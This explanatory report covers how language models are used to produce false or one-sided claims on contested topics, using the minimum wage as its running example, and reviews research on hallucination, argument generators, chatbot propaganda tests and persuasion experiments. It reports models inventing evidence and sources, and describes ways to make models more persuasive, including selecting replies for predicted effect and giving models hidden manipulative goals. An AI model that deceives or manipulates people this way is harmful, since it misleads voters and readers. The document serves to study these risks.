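# Misuse of language models to make false or one-sided claims on contested public topics, and whether detectors can filter them

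## What counts as a claim, a contested topic and a misleading statement

Large language models can argue fluently for either side of most public disputes. A campaigner, a company or a government can use one to produce hundreds of short arguments for or against a policy in minutes. Some of those arguments will be sound. Others may be false, cite made-up evidence, or describe one side of a question accurately and leave out the other. Researchers have worried about this use since around 2019, when models first wrote convincing paragraphs. How to protect public debate depends on which of these problems a statement has.

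### Models, prompts and classifiers

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. The training procedure compares the program's predictions with the actual next words and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to make correct predictions more likely. The program then writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text.

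A *prompt* is the text a person gives the model, such as a question or an instruction to write a speech. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which shifts the model toward a particular style or task. AI firms use it to shape a model's behavior after building it, a stage that the Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026) calls "post-training" in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Training promotes truth only indirectly. The basic training rewards text that resembles the training text, and although later training can reward accuracy, a model that is working normally can still write a fluent false sentence.

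A *classifier* sorts texts into categories. Developers give it examples with labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", and it learns to score new texts. The operator sets a threshold, and every text that scores above it goes into the category. Lowering a spam filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches more spam but also removes more legitimate messages. Moving the threshold doesn't change what the score measures. If the labels recorded whether a text was about taxes, a high score means that the text is probably about taxes but doesn't indicate whether it is true.

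### A dispute about facts and values

A *contested topic* is a public question on which people disagree about facts, values, or both. Whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour is a useful example because both sides quote official estimates. The federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009, though many states set a higher one.

In 2019, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with economic estimates, analyzed the proposal for a $15 minimum wage. CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* estimated that if the minimum wage reached $15 in 2025, 1.3 million people who would otherwise have jobs would be out of work in an average week. This was the median estimate, and CBO saw a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. It also estimated that pay would rise for 17 million workers who would otherwise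 earn less than $15, and that on balance 1.3 million people (coincidentally the same number) would leave poverty.

The factual part of the dispute is the size of these effects. It depends largely on the elasticity of employment, which is the percentage by which employment among the affected workers changes when their wages rise by 1 percent. CBO took a median of −0.25 from the research literature, which means that a 10 percent raise would cut employment in that group by 2.5 percent. The underlying studies ranged from +0.4, a gain in jobs, to −1.7. The agency used −0.38 for the $15 plan, about one and a half times the short-run figure, because employers would have years to adjust. The economist Arindrajit Dube reviewed much the same research for the British government and arrived at −0.17. Better data could narrow the gaps between these estimates.

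Even perfect data would not settle the value part of the dispute. If everyone accepted the median estimates, people could still disagree about whether raises for 17 million workers justify lost work for 1.3 million, or whether the $8 billion a year that poor families would gain outweighs the $16 billion that families above the poverty line would lose.

The proposed minimum wage has since risen to $20 and even $25, but the argument is much the same. The Week's *Can anyone live on $7.25 an hour?* (2026), a digest of press opinion from December, presents two columnists' views. Michael Hiltzik of the *Los Angeles Times* says the federal minimum still applies in 20 states, home to 129 million people. Michael Saltsman, in *The Wall Street Journal*, replies that about 0.1 percent of hourly workers earn $7.25. Both can be right. Hiltzik's figure counts everyone who lives in those states, including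 children, pensioners and surgeons. Saltsman's leaves out workers who earn more than $7.25 but would also get a raise, such as those on $8 or $12. A voter would need to know how many workers earn less than $15, which neither figure shows.

### Claims and stances

A *claim* is a short assertion that takes a position on a topic, or that someone offers in support of a position. *Stance* is whether a text supports or opposes a given proposal. *The workweek is the best time to start a family* (Gretz, Bilu and colleagues, 2020), an IBM study of machine-written claims, raised the question of misuse and its remedies. It phrases most topics as a proposal beginning "We should" and similarly defines a claim as a concise assertion with a clear stance on the topic. Neither definition requires a claim to be true.

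Other researchers define a claim differently. In argument mining, the field that extracts arguments from text by computer, a claim is the conclusion that a speaker wants others to accept, not including the evidence for it. People who build tools for fact-checkers use the word for any factual assertion of public interest. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) uses a broader sense than argument mining does, because someone who posts that a politician is great is expressing a position but hardly arguing for it. *What is the Essence of a Claim?* (2017), which compared claims from several collections, says that the exact definition can be arbitrary and depends on the domain and the task. The definition matters because it determines what claim-detection software is built to detect.

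### Five kinds of statement

People on either side of the $15 question might make any of the following statements, and a language model could write all of them.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| False factual claim | "No study has ever found that raising the minimum wage costs jobs." |
| Claim with invented evidence | "A survey of 900 diners in Ohio found that a $15 wage would close one in three." (Nobody ran this survey.) |
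| True but selective claim | "Official economists estimated that a $15 minimum wage would cost 1.3 million jobs." |
| Opinion | "Nobody who works full time should be poor." |
| Fair argument for one side | "The official estimate is 1.3 million jobs lost, but 17 million workers would get a raise, and I think that is worth the price." |

The statement about studies is plainly false. CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an interactive tool last updated in 2024, explains that many studies have found little or no effect on employment and many others have found substantial job losses. Forecasts are harder to call false than statements about the existing evidence. The claim that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate no jobs at all contradicts CBO's median estimate, but "about zero" is at the edge of its likely range, so it would be fairer to call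 the claim overconfident than false.

The Ohio survey's conclusion might even be right, since some diners might well close, but the claim that somebody carried out the survey is false. Such a claim also takes more work to check, because the checker has to search for something that does not exist and can never be quite sure of having looked everywhere.

A selective claim is accurate but misleads the reader by leaving out relevant facts. Quoting only the job-loss figure leaves out the raises, the people who leave poverty and the width of the range, while quoting only the poverty figure leaves out the lost jobs. The trade publication HR Dive observed at the time that advocates on both sides drew on the 2019 analysis. Two years later the agency estimated that a new bill would mean 1.4 million fewer jobs and 900,000 fewer people in poverty, and Fortune (2021) reported both figures. The conservative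 think tank American Experiment mentioned only the jobs in its headline, *CBO: A $15 minimum wage will lead to 1.4 million job losses*, although the article gives both figures and discusses trade-offs. Anyone who read only the headline would have missed the estimated fall in poverty.

A *one-sided claim* is a claim, possibly true, that misleads by leaving out important evidence or arguments. Every claim leaves out most of what could be said about a topic, and people on opposite sides will disagree about which omissions are important. A checker can sometimes identify a false claim using a single document, but needs information about the whole dispute to identify a one-sided one.

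An *opinion* is a claim that evidence cannot readily prove or disprove. Gretz and colleagues gave human raters roughly this test. Under their guidelines, "gambling is an important basic right" is an opinion, whereas the claim that school vouchers are the most effective way to raise achievement is factual, whether or not it is true, because one could compare grades. The raters' agreement averaged 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged 0.81 when they judged which side a sentence supported. So people can tell which side a sentence supports far more reliably than whether it makes a factual claim, which complicates any remedy that begins by picking out the factual claims.

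The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the $15 minimum wage, gives a real example of fair argument. Its statement argues that the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) job-loss estimate overstates the harm, since a worker who loses employment because of the increase can still earn more over the year. Readers can check this against CBO's own account, which describes two extremes: a large group of workers might move in and out of jobs, with better pay in the weeks they work, or a small group might stay out of work indefinitely and never receive the higher wage. The institute emphasizes the possibility that favors its case, but it openly presents the job-loss estimate.

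### Misuse and advocacy

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to mislead. The user wants readers to believe something the user knows is false or has no evidence for, or to come away with a picture the user knows is one-sided. Asking a model for the Ohio survey is misuse, and so is picking out the bare job-loss figure to hide the rest. The opinion and the fair argument are not misuse, however many versions of them a model writes. Posting them under a thousand invented names would also deceive readers, but about who is speaking rather than about the minimum wage.

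Arguing for one side is not wrong in itself. Courts and parliaments depend on it. Each advocate makes the best case for a position, everyone present knows this, and the opponent supplies what is missing. The same reasoning applies when a user asks a model to play devil's advocate. The blogger Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, treats such statements, which the AI company Anthropic calls "performative assertions", as an exception to a strict rule against lying. But this justification holds only while the audience knows that the speaker is playing a role. If a lobby group has a model write a paragraph and a reader takes it for a neighbor's considered view, the reader has no reason to look for the other side.

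### Persuasion, manipulation and intent

Simon draws the usual distinction that persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation gets around that process by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion more broadly, as any influence on belief or behavior. *Rational persuasion* uses relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the target room to deliberate. *Manipulation* gets around the target's capacity to reason, or weakens it, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. The broader definition of persuasion suits experiments because researchers typically measure how far people's views moved, which doesn't show whether good reasons or tricks moved them.

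Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Trickery fits short written claims well, while pressure, such as nagging or a guilt trip, has little to do with them. In Claudia Mills's version of the trickery account, the manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Robert Noggle's version also covers attention, so getting someone to dwell on a less relevant fact counts as manipulation too. On at least some accounts, then, a person can manipulate others by being selective about which true statements to make.

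Theorists who see manipulation as a form of trickery disagree about whose standard makes a reason bad. If the standard is the speaker's own, a campaigner who sincerely believes that only the job losses matter does not manipulate people by citing only those losses. If the standard is objective, the same campaigner may be manipulating them. Under the definitions above, misuse depends on what the user knew, but a one-sided claim is misleading regardless of what the speaker believed.

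Models also mislead people when nobody has asked them to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies influence and manipulation as malicious use, and unreliable output as a malfunction. Under this classification, a model malfunctions if it gives the imaginary Ohio survey to a student who asked a neutral question about the minimum wage, and is misused if a lobbyist asks it to invent the survey. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) focuses on cases like the student's, in which no identifiable human intention explains the influence. The misleading sentence can be identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish them.

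There is also a middle ground. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal in two arms of their experiments. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, but left the method open. People in the second arm still talked to an adviser that argued for one side and had a purpose they did not know about. Asking a model to win an argument without lying is an ordinary request, and it can produce a selective case in which a fact-checker would find nothing false.

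### Two proposed protections

One proposed protection is to show people both sides. In a note on ethics, Gretz and colleagues hope that a misrepresentation of one side will come to light if the same system also argues for the other. The alternative is filtering, in which a classifier scores each text and the operator removes or flags whatever passes a threshold. Filters for this purpose are often called claim detectors, but a tool with that name may test whether a text is a claim about the topic at all, whether the claim is true, or whether a machine wrote it. A tool that does one of these well will not necessarily do another well.

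## How language models produce plausible claims, and how many are true

Developers train language models on text that contains many arguments about public questions. Some writers say that raising the minimum wage will hurt small businesses, and others say that it will lift families out of poverty. After the words "raising the minimum wage will", a model that predicts the next word well has to give both continuations a fairly high probability, and it gives almost none to "make the sea less salty". It can therefore write plausible claims for either side. Its probabilities depend on what people write, which includes many false claims.

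### Copied and invented falsehoods

A model can copy a falsehood from its training text or make up a new one. Large collections of text contain many errors, and models reproduce some of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models would make up falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof connects writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible falsehoods, then uses the model to sort them, labeling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would have to give them very little probability, so it would also sort the mixture well. It follows that a model that sorts badly must write falsehoods. In symbols:

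err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_sort is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible plausible falsehoods, which is often tiny. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Basic training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. When |V|/|E| and δ are both small, the share of statements that are false is at least about twice the share sorted wrongly.

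Correct statements are easy to tell from incorrect ones where facts follow a pattern, as spelling mostly does, and models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing else about a person reveals which of 365 dates is right. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in the training text, but many people's birthdays appear there only once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after basic training. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

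Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave an earlier version of the proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for basic training to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles. Language models are notorious for inventing references, so those errors must have a cause that this explanation doesn't cover.

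This suggests that a model will handle general claims and specific details differently on a disputed topic. Many texts assert that minimum wages cost jobs, so a model can easily learn that people say this. The percentage found by one small survey may appear once or not at all. A model that has already written "a survey of 900 diners in Ohio found that" must still continue the sentence, and it will write a number that looks right. A model could more easily have copied "No study has ever found job losses" from its training text, since campaigners write such claims.

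Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid inventing anything by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be useless for writing speeches, however.

### The IBM experiment

Gretz and colleagues built one of the first systems to generate short claims with a large language model. They used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 355 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is very small by current standards.

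They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the news model, on 55,024 claims that people had selected from newspaper articles, covering 192 topics. They fine-tuned another, the argument model, on 10,669 highly rated arguments about 71 topics. Each training example consisted of a topic, a separator and a claim, so after training, each model was most likely to write a claim when given a topic and a separator.

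The researchers generated new claims by entering a topic and letting the model continue the text. The program picked each word fragment at random from the 40 most likely, favoring the likelier ones, and stopped after at most 50 fragments. For the news model, the researchers also put the first sentence of the topic's Wikipedia page before the topic. In trials on 35 topics, this raised the share of plausible claims that took a side from 66 to 73 percent. Without the extra sentence, the news model had produced "The human condition is the greatest human achievement" when given a proposal to subsidize a human mission to Mars. The extra sentence did not help the argument model overall, so the researchers gave that model only the topic in the final test.

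The final test covered 96 new topics, such as solitary confinement and telemedicine. Each model wrote 20 texts per topic, and a claim detector kept the seven that scored highest as relevant claims, leaving 672 texts per model.

Crowd workers then judged the texts in two rounds. In the plausibility round, seven workers read each text without seeing the topic and said whether a human would plausibly make the statement, considering grammar, clarity and common sense. A text passed if at least 70 percent of them said yes. In the stance round, workers saw each text that had passed alongside the topic and decided whether the text supported the topic, contested it or did neither.

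For the news model, 82.4 percent of the texts were plausible, and 79.5 percent were plausible and took a side. For the argument model, the figures were 58.8 and 57 percent. These figures are less precise than they look, because the workers often disagreed about plausibility. Their agreement averaged 0.37 out of a possible 1.

A text could pass the plausibility test even if it was false. The workers' guidelines listed "global warming does not harm the environment" as an example of a text to accept, because someone might well say it even though it was probably false. The test removed falsehoods too odd for anyone to believe but let through believable ones, which are more likely to mislead. More than half of the news model's implausible texts contradicted common sense, including the one about the workweek that gave the study its title.

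The experiment also showed that the models depended heavily on their training text. In spring 2020 the researchers prompted the news model for claims about subsidizing COVID-19 drugs, a subject that hardly existed when OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text. Only 4 of 20 texts were coherent and relevant. Others were about HIV, and one was a claim that artificial sweeteners in food should be a crime. The model did better on mandatory face masks, with 12 usable texts out of 20, presumably because people had written about masks and disease before.

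### How many of the claims were true

Gretz and colleagues separated factual claims from opinions before checking how many of the claims were true. They took 200 plausible texts with a clear stance from each model and asked crowd workers to classify each text as a factual claim or an opinion. They counted a text as one or the other only if at least 70 percent of the workers agreed. By this standard, the news model produced 46 factual claims and 105 opinions, and the argument model produced 70 factual claims and 63 opinions.

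A professional debater with experience of such work then checked a random sample of the factual-looking claims.

| Debater's verdict | News model | Argument model |
|---|---|---|
| True | 13 | 21 |
| False | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed or not factual | 6 | 16 |
| Total checked | 23 | 40 |

A little over half the claims were true, although GPT-2 could not look anything up. Some were nearly trivial, such as the claim that speed limits are designed to reduce road deaths. The debater also accepted a claim that rat poisons "have been linked to" Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and migraines. One study reporting an association would be enough to make that wording true. Many of the mixed texts opened with an opinion and supported it with a fact, for example that we should keep chain stores because they provide a steady supply of goods.

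The debater marked three of the seven false claims as common in public discourse. One linked flu vaccination to higher rates of serious health complications, another linked polyamorous relationships to riskier sexual behavior, and the third was that the alternative vote, in which voters rank candidates, would disenfranchise voters. These three look like copied falsehoods. The other four may have been inventions, though nobody traced their origin.

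The audit is too small to give a reliable error rate. The news model made 13 true claims out of 23, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its share of true claims runs from about 37 to 74 percent. The debater was the only judge and checked only whether claims were true, so an accurate but one-sided claim would have counted as true.

### How many of the claims were new

The models did more than copy their training examples. Gretz and colleagues compared 169 texts from an early version of the news model with a large collection of claims on the same topics, which people had selected from newspapers. A text-similarity program found a close match for only 20 of the texts. Even this number overstates the overlap, because some matches had opposite meanings. For example, the program matched "natural gas has positive effects on the environment" with a newspaper claim that natural gas can have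 a negative effect.

Nonsense is usually new, so novelty is not always a merit. Of the 20 texts with a match in the collection, 19 were plausible and took a side, compared with 95 of the 149 without one. Still, those 95 claims were both usable and new. Crowd workers compared each of the 169 texts with its nearest newspaper claim and said which one most people would rather use to discuss the topic. They chose the newspaper claim in 71 cases and the generated one in 57, and were almost evenly split in 41.

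### Steering the argument

The IBM system took a topic and produced claims that could support either side. Also in 2020, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych built a generator (*Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*) that let the user choose the side and the *aspect*, the consideration an argument focuses on, such as cost or safety.

The researchers collected sentences about eight topics, including the minimum wage, from web pages and Reddit. Classifiers removed sentences that were not arguments and marked the rest as for or against, and another program identified which aspect of the topic each argument addressed. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on about 1.6 million of these sentences, grouped under labels giving their topic, side and aspect. A user could then type a label and get a matching argument. For example, "Minimum wage PRO poor" produced a sentence saying that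 raising the minimum wage would reduce government spending on food stamps. The requested aspect appeared in 74 to 79 percent of the arguments, compared with 8 percent for a model trained without aspect labels.

For "Nuclear Energy CON cancer", the generator wrote a sentence beginning "Studies show" that claimed people who live next to nuclear plants have a higher risk of cancer. Whether or not such studies exist, the generator had not consulted any. It wrote "studies show" because people often begin such arguments that way. When Schiller and colleagues requested an argument that nuclear waste is harmless, the generator wrote that the radioactivity would decay in about 300 years. Some components of the waste do largely decay in that time, but plutonium stays radioactive for many thousands of years. The researchers measured whether the arguments were well written and took the requested side,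 but did not check whether they were true.

Users who can choose which aspect of a topic a model writes about can easily argue selectively, for example by requesting a hundred sentences about lost jobs and none about other effects. Later work adapted claims to the audience. *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims* (Alshomary, Chen and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2 toward words associated with a reader's views on other issues, with modest success.

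### What has changed since 2020

Current models no longer need thousands of labeled examples to argue a position. A user can ask a chatbot for a 600-word speech, with sources, to persuade restaurant owners to oppose a $15 minimum wage, then ask it to answer objections. Many chatbots search the web as they write and link to the pages they use. Akbulut and colleagues used only instructions to set up their manipulative advisers.

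Developers also train current models much more heavily after the basic stage. Kalai and colleagues accept that this further training reduces some copied falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They argue that it does less to discourage guessing, because developers want high scores on standard tests, and most of those tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing a date correctly gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose deducting points for mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. If a mistake loses nine points, guessing raises the average score only when the answer is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

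### Errors that nobody asked for

Recent tests have measured how often chatbots state falsehoods on disputed subjects without being asked to. In August 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which describes a test it ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They started with 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

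About three-quarters of the 180 chatbot answers tested in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) challenged the falsehood at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots, for example, rejected a false premise about a monastery. Twelve answers, or about 7 percent, did not challenge the false story at all, and nearly a fifth fell in between. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

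Ordinary search did worse than the chatbots. In 18 of 120 cases (15 percent), the only relevant links on the first page of results repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed even more often, although Google's were mostly right and Microsoft Bing's were the worst. Google objected that such questions are rare. This is a fair point, so 7 percent should not be treated as chatbots' general error rate, but the test does show how they handle deliberate falsehoods. The test may also understate their errors, because NPR checked only the central facts of each answer.

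Results depend heavily on the chatbot and on what it finds online. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reported that in a separate NewsGuard test of ten false claims favorable to China, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time. In the NPR test, a quarter of answers fell short of a full debunking, though the questions were different. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president in the NPR test, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the petition in Mandarin, it cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed. A chatbot that searches the web can thus repeat recent falsehoods as well as those in its training text.

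Good sources seem to help in the same way. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also attract other accurate coverage, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

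Language models can make more errors on ordinary questions than on questions that promote false claims. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, reports tests of six models on elections in ten American states. Some were leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines or votes by noncitizens. In English, no model affirmed such claims more than 4 percent of the time, though two hedged in about a fifth of their answers. On ordinary questions about registration, identification and voting by mail, 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16 percent left out something a voter would need. In Spanish, 18 percent were outdated or wrong. Two answers gave the wrong date for Election Day.

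This pattern fits the statistical account. Journalists and officials have rebutted the famous false claims about American elections many times, while one state's deadline for mail ballots may appear on only a few pages and change the next year. The figures probably overstate the problem for the whole country, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose several of the states for their recent rule changes and legal disputes. They also asked each question only once, and a model can answer differently the next time.

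The links in chatbot answers and AI summaries are at best a partial safeguard. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Readers cannot tell which are which without looking for the evidence themselves.

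## How far generated arguments persuade, and why accuracy suffers

Since late 2024, researchers have measured how much language models change people's minds by having the models argue politics with tens of thousands of paid participants. In the largest experiment, they also counted and checked the models' factual claims. Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

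### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants first answered three questions about how much they agreed with a political position, and their answers were averaged into a score from 0 to 100. They then exchanged 2 to 10 rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them of that position, and answered the same three questions again.

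The change in one person's rating is a poor measure of persuasion. People give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and someone who spends ten minutes thinking about the minimum wage may change their mind on their own. The researchers therefore randomly assigned some participants to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference between their final ratings comes from the conversation, apart from sampling error. If the final ratings average 58 among people who talked to the model and 49 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 9 points. That average could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in five moved 45 points and the rest did not move.

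### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political positions, varying the models' training, instructions and information about the participant. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and persuaded people more than a written message did. Reading 200 words by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved them about 3 points more. Someone who can only post paragraphs online therefore loses about a third of the effect.

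Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training made the largest difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Their most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. The effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could do the same without facing any AI company's safeguards.

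A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tried eight, including instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, and use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. The instruction to present a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points from a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction.

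Model size and personalization mattered less. A tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This is much less than many people feared after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica claimed to target individual voters in 2016. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They saw no clear advantage for conversation either, but their study was much smaller.

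### The fall in accuracy

To check the models' facts, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from about 91,000 conversations, which yielded 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring 50 or less counted as inaccurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the automated ratings at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. All the sampled messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the automated ratings may be less reliable for other models' claims. Each claim was also rated separately, so a true but selective claim would have been rated accurate.

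By this measure, 19 percent of the claims were inaccurate. The share varied a great deal, and it tended to rise with persuasiveness.

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
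| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. When given it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. It was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations the models made 22.5 checkable claims on average, and 30.0 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent across all conditions. This amounts to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

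Kalai and colleagues' account of invented facts suggests a reason. A model that must keep producing evidence soon uses up the well-known facts on its side and moves on to obscure ones, where it is most likely to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, but they did test whether false claims made the arguments more persuasive. When they told one large open model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Both results suggest that the falsehoods are a byproduct of producing many claims quickly. Accuracy can also improve without reducing persuasion, as it did with fine-tuning.

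### Voters in three elections

People may hold their views on candidates more firmly than their views on policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

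The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. According to a news summary on the website Brewminate, the model arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters a little over 2 points, and the average shift in Canada and Poland was about 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than those researchers usually measure for video advertisements.

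Some participants also changed how they said they would vote. Americans who heard the case for Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who heard the opposite case, and the equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Participants stated these intentions minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked how they voted.

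Lin and colleagues told some of the models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this instruction cut the increase in intended votes for Poilievre from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. It made no reliable difference to intended votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so on this measure the evidence that facts make the models persuasive is mixed.

In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai conclude that persuasion by AI "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". If so, an honest campaigner on one side may spread more errors than an honest campaigner on the other, even with the same model and instructions. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, a warning that voters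 outside an experiment may not get.

### Models against expert humans

Skilled humans can also change minds, so a model's effect matters most where it exceeds what campaigns could already do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with expert humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The models had instructions to argue with facts, since that had worked best before.

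| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

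The best tournament performers, canvassers and debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but none was reliably better than the models. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practice against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and still trailed by 4.1 points.

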